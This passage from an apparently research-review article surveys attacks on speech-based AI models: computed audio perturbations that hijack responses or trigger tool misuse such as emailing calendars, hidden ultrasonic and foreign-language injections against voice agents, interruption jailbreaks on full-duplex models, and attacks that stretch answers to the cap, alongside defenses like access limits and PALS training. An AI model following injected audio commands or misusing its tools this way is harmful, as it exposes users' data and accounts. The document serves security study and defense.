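- adopt a persona, or
- misuse a tool.

Average success rates for these behaviors ranged from 79% to 96%. SpeechGPT was the exception, with rates of 15% to 42% on the five behaviors that involve no tools. The researchers attribute this to its small codebook of 1,000 audio codes. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio also take codes as input but have more than 16,300 each, and the attack worked about as well on them as on models that take vectors. If this explanation is right, a small codebook protects a model better than the use of codes alone.

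The table shows how often the three models that could use tools carried out the attacker's action with the right details. The ranges cover two ways of wording the chosen answer.

| Unauthorized action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar and email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

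Voxtral-Mini did better on the last action because it often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email. An honest user would then have had a chance to stop the attack.

Averaging over many requests was the main reason the sounds worked on new ones. On Voxtral-Mini, sounds computed for a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the behavior, while sounds computed for many requests worked on more than 77%. Sounds computed for only 20 sample requests still worked on at least 64%, so an attacker needs only a rough idea of what people ask.

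The attack also worked when the altered part was a small fraction of a long recording. The researchers altered 15 seconds of business calls to try to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, respond that it heard nothing. The attack succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%, so a participant who speaks for half a minute in a meeting could provide enough sound for the attack.

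The weakest part of the claim about AudioHijack is that its changes are imperceptible. It spreads them through the recording so that they resemble room echo, and the altered speech scored 3.16 out of 4.5 for sound quality. But the researchers report no listening test, and they compared the altered speech with a version of the original to which they had already added echo. The score therefore doesn't measure the effect of the echo itself, which a listener who knows the original might notice.

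### From open models to commercial services

Microsoft and Mistral offer hosted versions of some of these open models. The researchers sent altered recordings to three of these hosted models and gave them the same tools as in the local tests. Success rates for the six behaviors ranged from 53% to 98% on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, from 52% to 97% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini and from 14% to 65% on Mistral's larger Voxtral Small. Tool misuse succeeded 58% of the time on Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Voxtral Mini and 41% on Voxtral Small.

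The tests used only recordings that had already worked on a local model. The rates therefore measure what share of those recordings also worked on the service, and a newly computed attack would succeed less often. For the first two services, the attacker also had a close copy of the target, which nobody outside OpenAI and Google has for GPT-4o or Gemini.

Voxtral Small is the more informative case because the researchers computed its attacks on Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. The transfer between them gives some support to Ziv and colleagues' warning that one public encoder could expose many models. Peri and colleagues found much poorer transfer between models with a common encoder, but their attacks also had to overcome refusals, and they did not preselect successful attacks in the same way. Precise targets transferred worst here too. Only 14%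 of the attacks made Voxtral Small show the phishing link, while 65% made it refuse a request.

### Speaking over the user

AudioHijack's attacker needs a model's weights and time to prepare a recording. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who have neither the weights nor control of the recording, and instead play an instruction while the user is speaking. They make the hidden speech louder, compress it to fit the time available and open it with a phrase that resembles a system message, so that the model may treat the instruction as more important than the user's request.

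The AudioAgentSecurity benchmark contains 2,160 attack recordings in eight scenarios, from smart homes to personal finance. The recordings disguise the instructions in ten ways. Two use sounds too high for people to hear, five make the speech sound like noise or a whisper, and three leave it audible but hard to follow, for example by using a foreign language. Eleven agents received the mixed sound in a sandbox, an isolated test system that records tool calls without affecting real accounts. A language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whether each agent had followed the attacker or the user.

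The attack succeeded most often on gemini-3-pro-preview, with an average success rate of 69.10% over the ten disguises. The table gives rounded results for six of the agents and the average for all 11.

| Agent | Followed the attacker | Completed the user's request, no attack | Completed the user's request, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-pro-preview | 69% | 93% | 41% |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 60% | 82% | 37% |
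| gpt-4o-audio-preview | 50% | 83% | 29% |
| qwen3-omni-flash | 45% | 94% | 35% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 33% | 62% | 17% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 27% | 42% | 10% |
| Average of all 11 | 49% | 76% | 25% |

A low rate in the first column can simply mean that an agent is bad at following instructions. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite completed only 42% of ordinary requests, so it would have failed at many of the attacker's as well. Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough correction. The corrected rates are 74% for gemini-3-pro-preview and 64% for gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a much smaller gap than between their first-column rates of 69% and 27%.

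Qwen3-omni-flash handled ordinary requests as well as gemini-3-pro-preview did but followed the attacker's instructions far less often. This is a counterexample to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that models become more vulnerable as they get better at understanding audio. Something other than skill must also matter, perhaps how each developer trained its model to choose between competing instructions.

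Success depended even more on how the command was disguised than on which agent was attacked. Ultrasonic commands succeeded 82% of the time on average and foreign-language ones 72%, but whispered ones only 6%. In a digital test, the success of ultrasonic commands depends on how the researchers simulated the microphone. Even a successful attack may be noticed. Agents under attack completed only a quarter of the users' requests, and a user who asks for the weather and does not get it may suspect that something is wrong.

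The researchers then played attacks through loudspeakers. At half a meter, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it stood at a right angle. At 2 to 5 meters, foreign-language commands succeeded in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance, but with a single reported case for each combination, these results show only that the attack is possible.

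Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory also used a commercial phone with the Doubao assistant while the researchers injected commands. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Sending them required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. Volunteers often heard the foreign-language and dialect commands but did not understand them. In one demonstration, the phone shared its user's live location with the attacker by text message. The paper's text places this demonstration in a noisy office, but its illustration shows a quiet one, so it is unclear how difficult the conditions were. The phone test also does not show that integrated models cause the vulnerability, because an ultrasonic command could work on a cascade too.

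Researchers carried out all of these attacks, including those on the phone and on Microsoft's and Mistral's services. Neither paper documents an outsider using hidden sound to take over somebody's assistant.

### What access controls can stop

An operator can limit what a model is able to do, even if the model cannot reliably separate legitimate instructions from injected ones. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested such limits on voice agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a logistics company. The attacker in these tests is the caller, not a third party, but the same limits would apply to an injected command.

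GPT-4o played the attacker, adopting five personas such as an impatient customer or a confused elderly person. Each conversation could last up to ten turns. The agent could read customer records directly in one setup, but in the other it could only send queries to an intermediary and read the results. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among seven models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

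| Attacker's aim | Agent reads records directly | Agent can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9–18% | 0% |
| Obtain private data | 14–28% | 0% |
| Gain powers the caller should not have | 6–28% | 3–15% |
| Plant false instructions or records | 4–19% | 7–15% |
| Waste the service's time on other tasks | 37–72% | 45–71% |

Restricting access stopped every attempt to get past the identity check or obtain private data. An agent that never sees the answer to a security question cannot reveal it or accept one that is only close. The restriction did much less against attacks that depended on the agent's willingness to go along with the caller. With the restriction in place, planting false instructions succeeded slightly more often on all five OpenAI and Google models and less often on Alibaba's two.

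Such small changes are weak evidence. Li and colleagues describe 50 attempts per aim for each model, but 50 attempts cannot produce the 9.5% rate they report for GPT-4o, so it is unclear how many conversations the figures are based on. GPT-4o, one of the seven models tested, also judged the results. Human attackers got past the identity check more often than the synthetic callers, which suggests that the figures for direct access are too low.

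The zeros are less reassuring for prompt injection, because an injected command arrives during the session of a user who has already passed the identity check, and it asks for things that this user is allowed to do. The calendar theft in the AudioHijack tests used only tools that the assistant legitimately had. Useful limits therefore apply to the action, such as who may receive an email or how much money the assistant may send without confirmation.

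A cascade also needs these limits, because a compromised recognizer like those of Krčo and colleagues can insert a request for a bank transfer into the transcript.

### The same instruction as text and as speech

Injected instructions can be less effective as speech than as text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) converted untrusted documents into images, or in a smaller test into synthetic speech, and left the user's request as text. The models could still use the documents but obeyed the instructions inside them less often than when the documents were text.

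The speech test combined four reading tasks, 14 actions an attacker might want, and seven fixed phrasings of the injection. An attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's tool.

| Model | Success, document as text | Success, document as speech | Reading task completed under attack, text → speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 27.3% | 1.3% | 100% → 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 50.5% | 15.8% | 82.1% → 93.4% |

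The provider of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus blocked the text version of one of the seven phrasings before it reached the model, which probably lowered both of that model's text figures. The drop in attacks may therefore be larger than the table shows, and the apparent improvement in the reading task may not be real.

The researchers attribute the effect to training. Models learn to follow instructions mostly from written examples, while images and sounds usually appear as things to describe or transcribe. Two experiments with images support this explanation. In Qwen3.5-9B, training to follow instructions raised the success rate of injections in text by 66.6 percentage points, but that of injections in images by only 4.8 points. When the researchers trained three models on harmless instructions presented as images, the success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to 19 points.

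They did not repeat these experiments with sound. If the explanation holds there too, a model that learns to take spoken orders, as a voice assistant must, will lose some of the protection. Zhang and colleagues call the speech result a proof of concept, and they tested it only with fixed phrasings. In their tests with images, attackers who adapted to the defense succeeded against 97.8% of the banking tasks they tried on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, while fixed phrasings succeeded in only about half of the cases in a broader test.

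These results are compatible with the high success rates of AudioHijack and AudioAgentSecurity, because the attackers control different things. In the speech test, the attacker writes the words, but the defender's synthesizer produces the sound, so the attacker can't add a perturbation. The trusted request also stays in text, which gives the model a reliable way to tell it apart from the attacker's words. In AudioHijack, the attacker shapes the sound itself. In AudioAgentSecurity, the user and the attacker both speak, so neither has the advantage of text. A model can give speech less authority than text on average and still give it enough for an attack to succeed.

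The speech result also complicates the comparison with cascades, because a cascade turns a stranger's words in a recording into text, the form in which Zhang and colleagues' models followed instructions most often. An integrated model that receives the recording as sound might therefore ignore a plainly spoken injection that a cascade would follow, but still be vulnerable to computed sounds such as AudioHijack's. None of these studies tested this on an integrated model and its matched cascade.

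## Interruption and continuous listening

The attacks described so far reach a model before it starts to answer. A full-duplex model keeps listening while it speaks, so an attacker can also act in the middle of an answer. Such models are now in everyday use. ChatGPT's voice mode began as a cascade and later became a single model that still took turns, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) lists full-duplex models as the new default for both paying and free users.

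Only two studies, both from September 2026, appear to attack full-duplex models specifically. Neither tested a commercial model such as GPT-Live or played sound in a real room. Three of the five systems they attacked follow Moshi's design.

### A new decision every 80 milliseconds

A turn-taking model has the user's complete request before it generates the first word of its answer. Nothing the user says afterwards can change that answer, except by stopping it. A full-duplex model such as Moshi instead takes in and generates a little more speech in every 80-millisecond frame. In simplified form, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, describe this as

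next frame of own text and speech = Seq(user's frames so far, own frames so far)

If an attacker makes a harmful request and speaks again while the model is refusing, the new speech enters the context beside the unfinished refusal. Two seconds of speech adds 25 frames, each of which can change what the model says next. The attacker can therefore choose when to speak as well as what to say. A speech recognizer doesn't produce answers that an attacker could interrupt.

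According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, GPT-Live chooses several times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. A well-timed sound might influence any of these choices, but neither of the two studies tested attacks on tool calls.

Continuous listening also exposes a model to people who are not trying to attack it. *MTR-DuplexBench* measured how well models ignore background speech that does not come from the user. Moshi succeeded 53% of the time in the first round of a conversation and 26% on average over ten rounds. Freeze-Omni, which uses a separate speech detector to manage its turns, succeeded about 1% of the time. A turn-taking model and a cascade scored zero only because the researchers assumed both would stop talking as soon as they detected any speech. A bystander can apparently disrupt all of these designs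 by talking.

Ordinary interruptions did not make the models less safe in the same benchmark. Over ten rounds, Moshi refused 91.0% of harmful requests when the user waited for it to finish and 90.7% when the user interrupted. However, each interruption was the next harmful request in the series. The user never pressed the model to comply with a request it was already refusing.

### Interrupting a refusal

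In *Duplex Jail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) tested interruptions that pressure the model. Their method, DuplexJail, plays the same short recorded phrase into the user's channel for every request. It adapts prefilling, a jailbreak for text models in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In DuplexJail, the attacker can only speak, as any user can, and cannot edit the model's words.

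The researchers timed the phrase in two ways. With a fixed delay, it started half a second or one second after the request ended, which requires no access to the model. In the refusal-triggered version, software monitored the model's text stream for expressions of refusal and played the phrase in the next frame. As controls, they played it immediately after the request and after the model finished its answer, as in an ordinary follow-up.

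The tests covered four open models. PersonaPlex, from Nvidia, uses Moshi's architecture and adds control over the model's voice and role, according to *M3-DuplexBench* (2026). PersonaPlex-RL is the same model after further training by Kyutai, which developed Moshi. FLM-Audio and BayLing-Duplex come from other developers. A synthetic voice read 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, another standard collection. Whisper transcribed each complete answer, and a classifier labelled it harmful or harmless. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three runs with the phrase that had worked best in a preliminary test.

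| Model and requests | No attack | Right after the request | 0.5 s later | 1 s later | At a refusal | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, AdvBench | 6.5 | 29.3 | 38.2 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| PersonaPlex-RL, AdvBench | 9.4 | 39.9 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 48.6 | 37.9 |
| FLM-Audio, AdvBench | 19.3 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 20.2 |
| BayLing-Duplex, AdvBench | 41.2 | 34.2 | 21.6 | 15.3 | – | 40.3 |
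| PersonaPlex, HarmBench | 11.0 | 19.5 | 25.7 | 20.5 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| PersonaPlex-RL, HarmBench | 14.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 30.2 | 28.3 |
| FLM-Audio, HarmBench | 6.5 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| BayLing-Duplex, HarmBench | 31.3 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 8.8 | – | 25.7 |

On PersonaPlex, the share of harmful answers to AdvBench requests rose from 6.5% to 40.3%. Watching the text stream for a refusal worked no better than waiting one second, so an attacker gains little from access to the stream.

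The rise to 40.3% probably overstates the attack's effect somewhat, because the phrase was chosen using this same model and these same requests. On HarmBench, which was not used to choose the phrase, the best result for PersonaPlex was 25.7%, up from 11.0%. One reason for the weaker result may be that the model used a recognizable refusal less often. The trigger fired in about 84% of AdvBench trials but only 59% of HarmBench trials. This explains only part of the difference, because dividing the gain by the share of trials with an interruption still gives about 35 points for AdvBench and 19 for HarmBench.

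### How much depends on timing

Most of the effect on PersonaPlex does not require an interruption. On AdvBench, the phrase added 24.7 points when it came after the answer and 33.8 points when it came one second after the request, so the timing accounts for about 9 points, roughly a quarter of the gain. A user could say the same phrase as a follow-up to a turn-taking model or a cascade, although Roh and colleagues did not test either.

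On HarmBench, even that quarter is doubtful. On PersonaPlex, a half-second delay was only 2 points better than a follow-up, less than the variation between runs. A one-second delay was worse than a follow-up. On PersonaPlex-RL, playing the phrase immediately after the request worked better than either fixed delay.

The wording of the phrase matters at least as much as its timing. The researchers list eight phrases from their preliminary test on PersonaPlex, where 6.2% of answers were harmful without an interruption. The most effective phrase raised this rate to 37.9%, but four others lowered it to 1.5% or less. Together with Moshi's steady refusals in MTR-DuplexBench, these results suggest that interruption alone does not weaken a model's refusals.

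The phrase in the table had almost no effect on FLM-Audio. A different phrase raised the model's share of harmful answers from 19.3% to 29.6% on AdvBench and from 6.5% to 20.2% on HarmBench, but only with the half-second delay. In AdvBench recordings without an interruption, FLM-Audio had started speaking by that point in just 5% of cases. The phrase therefore probably reached the model as an addition to the request, so the best result on FLM-Audio hardly counts as an interruption attack. The effect disappeared with a one-second delay, when the model would normally have been speaking in 79% of cases.

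On BayLing-Duplex, the phrase lowered the share of harmful answers, from 41.2% to 15.3% on AdvBench with the one-second delay. This does not necessarily mean that the model became safer, because the classifier judged only what the model said aloud. Roh and colleagues point out that an interruption may silence a model or cut its answer short. An answer that stops before the harmful part counts as harmless, but a user who wants the rest can ask again without interrupting.

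The other results for BayLing-Duplex fit this explanation. When the phrase came ten seconds after the request, by which time the model had said much more, the share of harmful answers was again close to its normal level. When the phrase came after the answer, the share was 40.3%. Comparing answer lengths with and without the interruption would show whether the model was refusing or merely stopping, but Roh and colleagues do not report them.

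The four models were also tested under different conditions. Both versions of PersonaPlex had a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. The other two models did not, because FLM-Audio's released interface does not accept such an instruction and BayLing-Duplex malfunctioned when given one. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of which model is safer.

### Training a model to converse more naturally

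Developers now train full-duplex models directly to react quickly when somebody interrupts. Ohashi and colleagues trained Moshi and PersonaPlex with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. The models scored higher for staying silent while the user paused, answering promptly when the user finished, making short acknowledgments at the right moments, and responding quickly to interruptions. A language model also scored the relevance and naturalness of some answers. None of the scores rewarded a model for refusing a harmful request.

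Whether this training affected refusals depended on the conversations used. Fisher contains telephone calls between strangers, and Seamless Interaction contains conversations between actors and between members of the public. In the safety test, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime played a user who pressed the tested model over several turns. A language model then scored how well the tested model recognized and resisted the hazard, with higher scores being better.

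| Model | Before training | Trained on Fisher | Trained on Seamless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 2.72 | 2.82 | 3.44 |
| PersonaPlex | 3.26 | 3.00 | 3.28 |

Ohashi and colleagues suggest that the friendly, casual style of the Fisher calls made PersonaPlex less cautious. In their example, the trained model answers a harmful request with "Yeah" and other short signs of agreement. But the original PersonaPlex also fails to refuse there, and the researchers give no margin of error for the quarter-point drop. Moshi's score rose with both sets.

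The version of PersonaPlex trained on Seamless looks unharmed in this table, but Roh and colleagues, who call it PersonaPlex-RL, found that it gave more harmful answers than the original even without an attack. The rates were 9.4% compared with 6.5% on AdvBench and 14.7% compared with 11.0% on HarmBench. It is unclear whether the training also made interruptions more effective. With the best fixed delay, the phrase raised the rate of harmful answers more for PersonaPlex-RL than for the original on AdvBench (39.3 and 33.8 percentage points) but less on HarmBench (12.3 and 14.7).

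*HiPLEX* (2026), a later paper on training full-duplex models, evaluated the released version of PersonaPlex-RL and could not match the published results. In one test, the model started talking during 82% of the user's pauses, whereas Ohashi and colleagues had reported 35%. The two groups may not have measured quite the same behavior, even though the model has the same name. Kyutai warns in its model card for *moshika-rl-seamless* that the conversational style of the training data can affect safety, and it recommends adding safety to the scores.

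### Perturbations below the masking threshold

The other study attacks a full-duplex model with computed sounds. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, present both an attack and a defense, which they call PALS. As in some of the 2019 attacks on recognizers, the perturbation has to stay below the masking threshold:

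energy of the added sound ≤ η² × masking threshold, at every moment and frequency

The number η limits the amplitude of the attacker's perturbation relative to the threshold at which a listener could hear it. The researchers express this limit in decibels as 20 × log₁₀(η). At 0 dB the perturbation may reach the threshold, and at −20 dB it may reach only a tenth of that amplitude. These values are not signal-to-noise ratios, which would compare the perturbation with the speech. The threshold comes from a standard mathematical model of hearing.

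The attacker has the model's weights and pursues one of three goals. A hijack forces a chosen response. Muting keeps the model silent, and succeeds if the model speaks in fewer than 5% of frames over ten seconds. A jailbreak puts a reusable three-second sound before harmful requests. The table gives success rates at 0 dB before and after PALS training.

| Goal | Undefended | After PALS training |
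|---|---|---|
| Hijack, as a file | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Hijack, over the air (simulated) | 46.3% | 4.7% |
| Muting, as a file | 88.4% | 11.2% |
| Jailbreak, as a file | 76.2% | 9.1% |

The over-the-air attacks took place in simulated rooms with echoes and, in some tests, other voices. In the hardest condition, the success rate against the undefended model fell to 29.4%.

Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that full-duplex models are especially exposed to attack because the microphone is always open and an attacker can poison a conversation early and exploit it later, but they do not test this. Their hijacking and muting attacks use a perturbation computed for one particular recording, so the attacker needs the speech in advance. The attacks also do not make use of the attacker's ability to choose a moment during the model's answer. They do show that perturbations known from recognizers and turn-taking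 models can also work on a full-duplex model.

The paper describes a "Moshi-style" agent with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further from an existing checkpoint that they do not name. It is therefore unclear whether the results apply to Moshi itself. The paper mentions released code, but nobody appears to have published a reproduction.

### How the defense works

PALS adds noise during training and teaches the model to respond as it would without the noise. Some of the noise goes into the sound, where it follows the masking threshold and so resembles what a hidden attack may contain. The rest goes into the encoder's vectors just before the tokenizer converts them to codes. It is strongest in the directions in which vectors with the same code normally vary most, because a perturbation has to push a vector past such variation to change its code. The training minimizes

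ordinary training loss + 4 × difference between the model's predictions with and without noise

One number, σ, sets the strength of both kinds of noise, and the main tests use σ = 0.25. Training requires no attacks and takes about 1.4 times as long as usual. Adversarial training took 3.4 times as long and left the hijack rate at 19.4%. The trained model runs at its normal speed, but its speech quality fell slightly, from 3.91 to 3.82 on an automatic scale.

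Both kinds of noise help prevent hijacks. The success rate rose from 8.3% to 14.9% without the noise in the sound, and to 13.6% when the noise at the encoder was equally strong in all directions.

The attackers in these tests knew about the defense, but attacking through a tokenizer requires an approximate gradient. A defense can look effective because the approximation has become worse, even if effective perturbations still exist. A common check is to keep raising the attacker's budget. If a perturbation far above the threshold still fails, the problem is probably the search. Shamsaie and Modarressi's tests stop at 0 dB, and the success rate stayed below 9% from −20 to 0 dB.

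### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change a decision, whatever method the attacker uses. Here the decision is which of nine kinds of response the model gives, not its exact words. To obtain the certificate, Shamsaie and Modarressi add random noise to the encoder's vectors 1,000 times and count how often each kind of response occurs. From the count for the most common one, they calculate a lower limit p on its true probability. The guaranteed radius is then

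radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a normal distribution below it. If p is 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The more consistent the responses are, the larger the perturbation that the model can provably withstand.

Even if all 1,000 responses are of the same kind, the guaranteed radius is only 0.616. In that case, the researchers can be 99.9% confident that the true probability of that kind of response is at least 99.31%. Φ⁻¹ of that probability is about 2.463, which is multiplied by 0.25 to give the radius. Ten times as many repetitions would raise the maximum only to about 0.80. In the tests, 47% of decisions had a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5.

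This radius applies to the encoder's vectors, but an attacker changes the sound. To convert the radius into a limit on changes to the sound, the researchers used 10,000 short recordings to estimate how much the encoder magnifies small changes. The maximum radius corresponds to a budget of about −26 dB, so the guarantee covers perturbations with about a twentieth of the amplitude of the strongest attacks tested. Even the weakest attacks, at −20 dB, had about twice the amplitude the guarantee covers.

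The researchers call the conversion heuristic because the encoder may magnify some sounds more than they estimated. The proof also covers only a version of the system that repeats each decision 1,000 times with fresh noise, which would take a lot of computation in a live conversation. The ordinary version, which produced the low success rates in the table, has no such guarantee.

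## Attacks on the spoken output

A full-duplex model such as Moshi generates sound throughout a conversation, but a turn-taking model must decide when to end each answer, and an attacker can interfere with that decision. The spoken answer can have other faults, such as audio that differs from the accompanying text or comes out in the user's own voice. Researchers appear to have attacked only the decision to end an answer, and the evidence on the other faults comes mostly from models that misbehaved without an attacker.

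### How a model stops speaking

At each step of its answer, a turn-taking model gives some probability to a stop token, which ends the answer. If the model never outputs this token, the software cuts the answer off at a maximum number of tokens, the cap.

The probability of stopping normally changes as the model speaks. It is low in the middle of a sentence and high once the answer is complete. As a simplified illustration, suppose it has the same value p at every step, and the cap is N tokens. Then

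expected length = (1 − (1 − p)^N) ÷ p

With a cap of N = 1,024 tokens and a probability p = 0.5% of stopping at each step, the average answer is about 199 tokens long. With p = 0.01%, the average rises to about 973 tokens, and about 90% of answers reach the cap. In this illustration, an attacker can therefore make most answers run to the cap by lowering the stopping probability by about half a percentage point at each step, without making the model say anything in particular.

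### Answers that run to the limit

Cheng and colleagues attacked this decision in August 2026. Their search adds a perturbation only to the parts of a recording that contain speech, and minimizes the sum of four terms:

- The stop term lowers the stop token's score, especially late in the answer, where the model would normally finish.
- The alternatives term raises the scores of the three likeliest tokens at each step. A model turns scores into probabilities by comparing them, so this makes stopping less likely.
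- The length term pushes an estimate of the answer's length toward the cap.
- The meaning term keeps the encoder's output close to its output for the original recording.

The test used 100 recordings from each of two public speech collections and capped answers at 1,024 tokens. An attack succeeded if the answer reached the cap. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

| Model | Original recording | Random noise | Stop-token score alone | All four terms | Success, all four terms |
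|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio | 198 | 206 | 857 | 942 | 87% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 214 | 211 | 870 | 920 | 84% |
| Qwen2-Audio (text answers) | 187 | 179 | 847 | 913 | 83% |

Even failed attempts lengthened the answers. Judging by the averages, the answers from LFM2.5-Audio and Fun-Audio-Chat that ended before the cap must have been nearly twice as long as normal.

The researchers then removed one term at a time. Removing the stop term cut the success rate from 84% to 12%. Removing any other term left it at 79% or higher, although removing the meaning term lowered the text's quality score from 4.75 to 3.92 out of 5. Most of the effect therefore comes from suppressing the stop token, which SlothSpeech, a 2023 attack on speech recognizers that Cheng and colleagues cite, also did. A simple version of that method succeeded 77% to 80% of the time on these three models, so the new terms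 added between 3 and 8 percentage points.

The length term's formula may explain why the term helped so little. As printed, the formula multiplies each possible length by the chance of stopping exactly there, which leaves out answers that never stop. In the illustration with p = 0.01%, it would give 49 tokens instead of 973, so the search would treat a nearly endless answer as a short one. The researchers' software may use a corrected version.

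It is unclear how much the attack would strain a service. Peak memory use rose by less than 2 GB on each of the three models. Cheng and colleagues did not report computing time or test whether other users had to wait longer, although answers more than four times as long must take considerably more computation. They chose the cap because their computing resources were limited, so the results do not show how long the answers would have continued without it. A cap also protects a provider, since with this one no answer could be much more than five times the normal length. If each token covered 80 milliseconds of sound, as one of Moshi's frames does, the longest answer would last 82 seconds.

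The attacker needs the model's weights and the complete recording in advance. Someone who submits their own files to a company that hosts a public model can have both. The attack is unlikely to work on a private model, because few of the perturbations worked on a model other than the one used to compute them.

The perturbation changes no sample by more than 0.0001 of full scale, about three of the 32,768 steps that a 16-bit audio file has on each side of zero. If the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, the perturbation is at least 60 dB quieter than the speech. Cheng and colleagues report no listening test, but their claim that people would not notice the perturbation is more believable than most such claims.

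Because the perturbation is faint, the attack is also fragile. MP3 compression and random noise about as strong as the perturbation both weakened it. A microphone in an ordinary room would probably pick up more noise than that, and the researchers report no test over the air. An attacker could allow for compression during the search, as Carlini and Wagner did, but only by making the perturbation louder.

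The equivalent attack on a full-duplex model would keep it from going silent or from letting the user interrupt. No published study appears to have tried this.

### When the speech departs from the text

In Cheng and colleagues' attack, the text stays close to normal while the audio fills with silence. Text and speech can also diverge without an attacker. *FlexiSLM* (2026), which presents a different speech model, reports that MiMo-Audio sometimes produces no speech, stops before the end of its text, or continues with words that are not in the text. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a benchmark of spoken Mandarin, found that several models matched speech to text well in short answers but repeated or left out phrases in long ones.

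The usual test transcribes the speech with a recognizer and compares the result with the model's text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TELEVAL*, use

consistency = 1 − word error rate between the text and the transcribed speech

The score also counts the recognizer's mistakes, and it gives every word the same weight. A 100-word answer that loses only the "not" in "do not take both pills" therefore scores as 99% consistent.

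*FlexiSLM*'s own model had an error rate of 5.8% in dialogue when generating 6.25 frames a second and 9.0% at five. When it read supplied sentences aloud, the rates were 2.9% and 4.2%. The two tests used different sentences, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that tests of reading aloud can make a dialogue model look more reliable than it is.

The important case for security is an answer whose text is harmless but whose speech is harmful, because a provider that filters only the text would let it through. No one appears to have published an attempt to produce such an answer.

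Turning on speech output can also change a model's text. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares Step-Audio 2 and Baichuan-Audio's text answers to the same spoken questions with speech output on and off. The answers were substantially less accurate with it on. The comparison measured accuracy, not refusals, but it is a reason to test a model's safety in the output mode people will use.

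*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the voice and text versions of four commercial assistants. In both, a user described being hurt in a quarrel, including a blow to the head. British medical guidance recommends encouraging anyone with concerns after a head injury to seek medical advice. The researchers gave the account to each version of each assistant 30 times and counted how often it told the user to get medical care.

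| Assistant | Advised medical care, text | Advised medical care, voice | Median words, text → voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 217 → 76 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 404 → 44 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 118 → 113 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 388 → 42 |

Shorter answers do not fully explain the drop, because GPT's spoken answers were about as long as its written ones. Gemini gave the advice every time through its developer interface, even though its answers there had a median length of only 45 words. However, that interface used a different Gemini model, which may explain the difference.

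For Claude and Gemini, a drop of five could be chance. The results for GPT and Grok are clearer, but they all come from a single story. The researchers may also have counted too generously, which would make the true figures for voice lower. In one example, they labeled a spoken remark that the injuries "sound concerning" as advice to get medical care.

### An answer in the user's own voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that, in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's. A cascade with a fixed synthetic voice could not have this fault. The Decoder described an example in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued the sentence in a voice similar to the user's.

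OpenAI does not explain the cause in the card. A likely cause is that the model predicts the next sound from a context that includes the user's speech. Some newer synthesizers copy a voice from an example recording in much the same way, but they are designed to do so.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only preset voices and added a separate classifier that blocks the output if the voice does not match the chosen one. In OpenAI's English test, the classifier caught every wrong voice (recall of 1.0), but 4% of the voices it flagged were correct (precision of 0.96).

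The classifier's precision depends on how often the model speaks in a wrong voice, and OpenAI does not report what share of its test samples had wrong voices. Suppose a classifier catches every imitation and wrongly flags one normal conversation in 1,000. If the model imitates a user in one conversation in 10,000, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. OpenAI also does not describe any test in which someone tried to deceive the classifier. Researchers have shown that perturbations can deceive similar checks used in voice authentication.

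Less has been published about newer models. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that testers had examined impersonation and voice cloning in GPT-Live with the safeguards around the model switched off. It says the model complied with its policies on both "by default", but gives no success rate or number of attempts. OpenAI's tables score answers on subjects such as self-harm and illegal behavior, and none covers the voice. No published study appears to have measured how often current dialogue models accidentally imitate a user's voice, or whether an attacker can make them imitate it.

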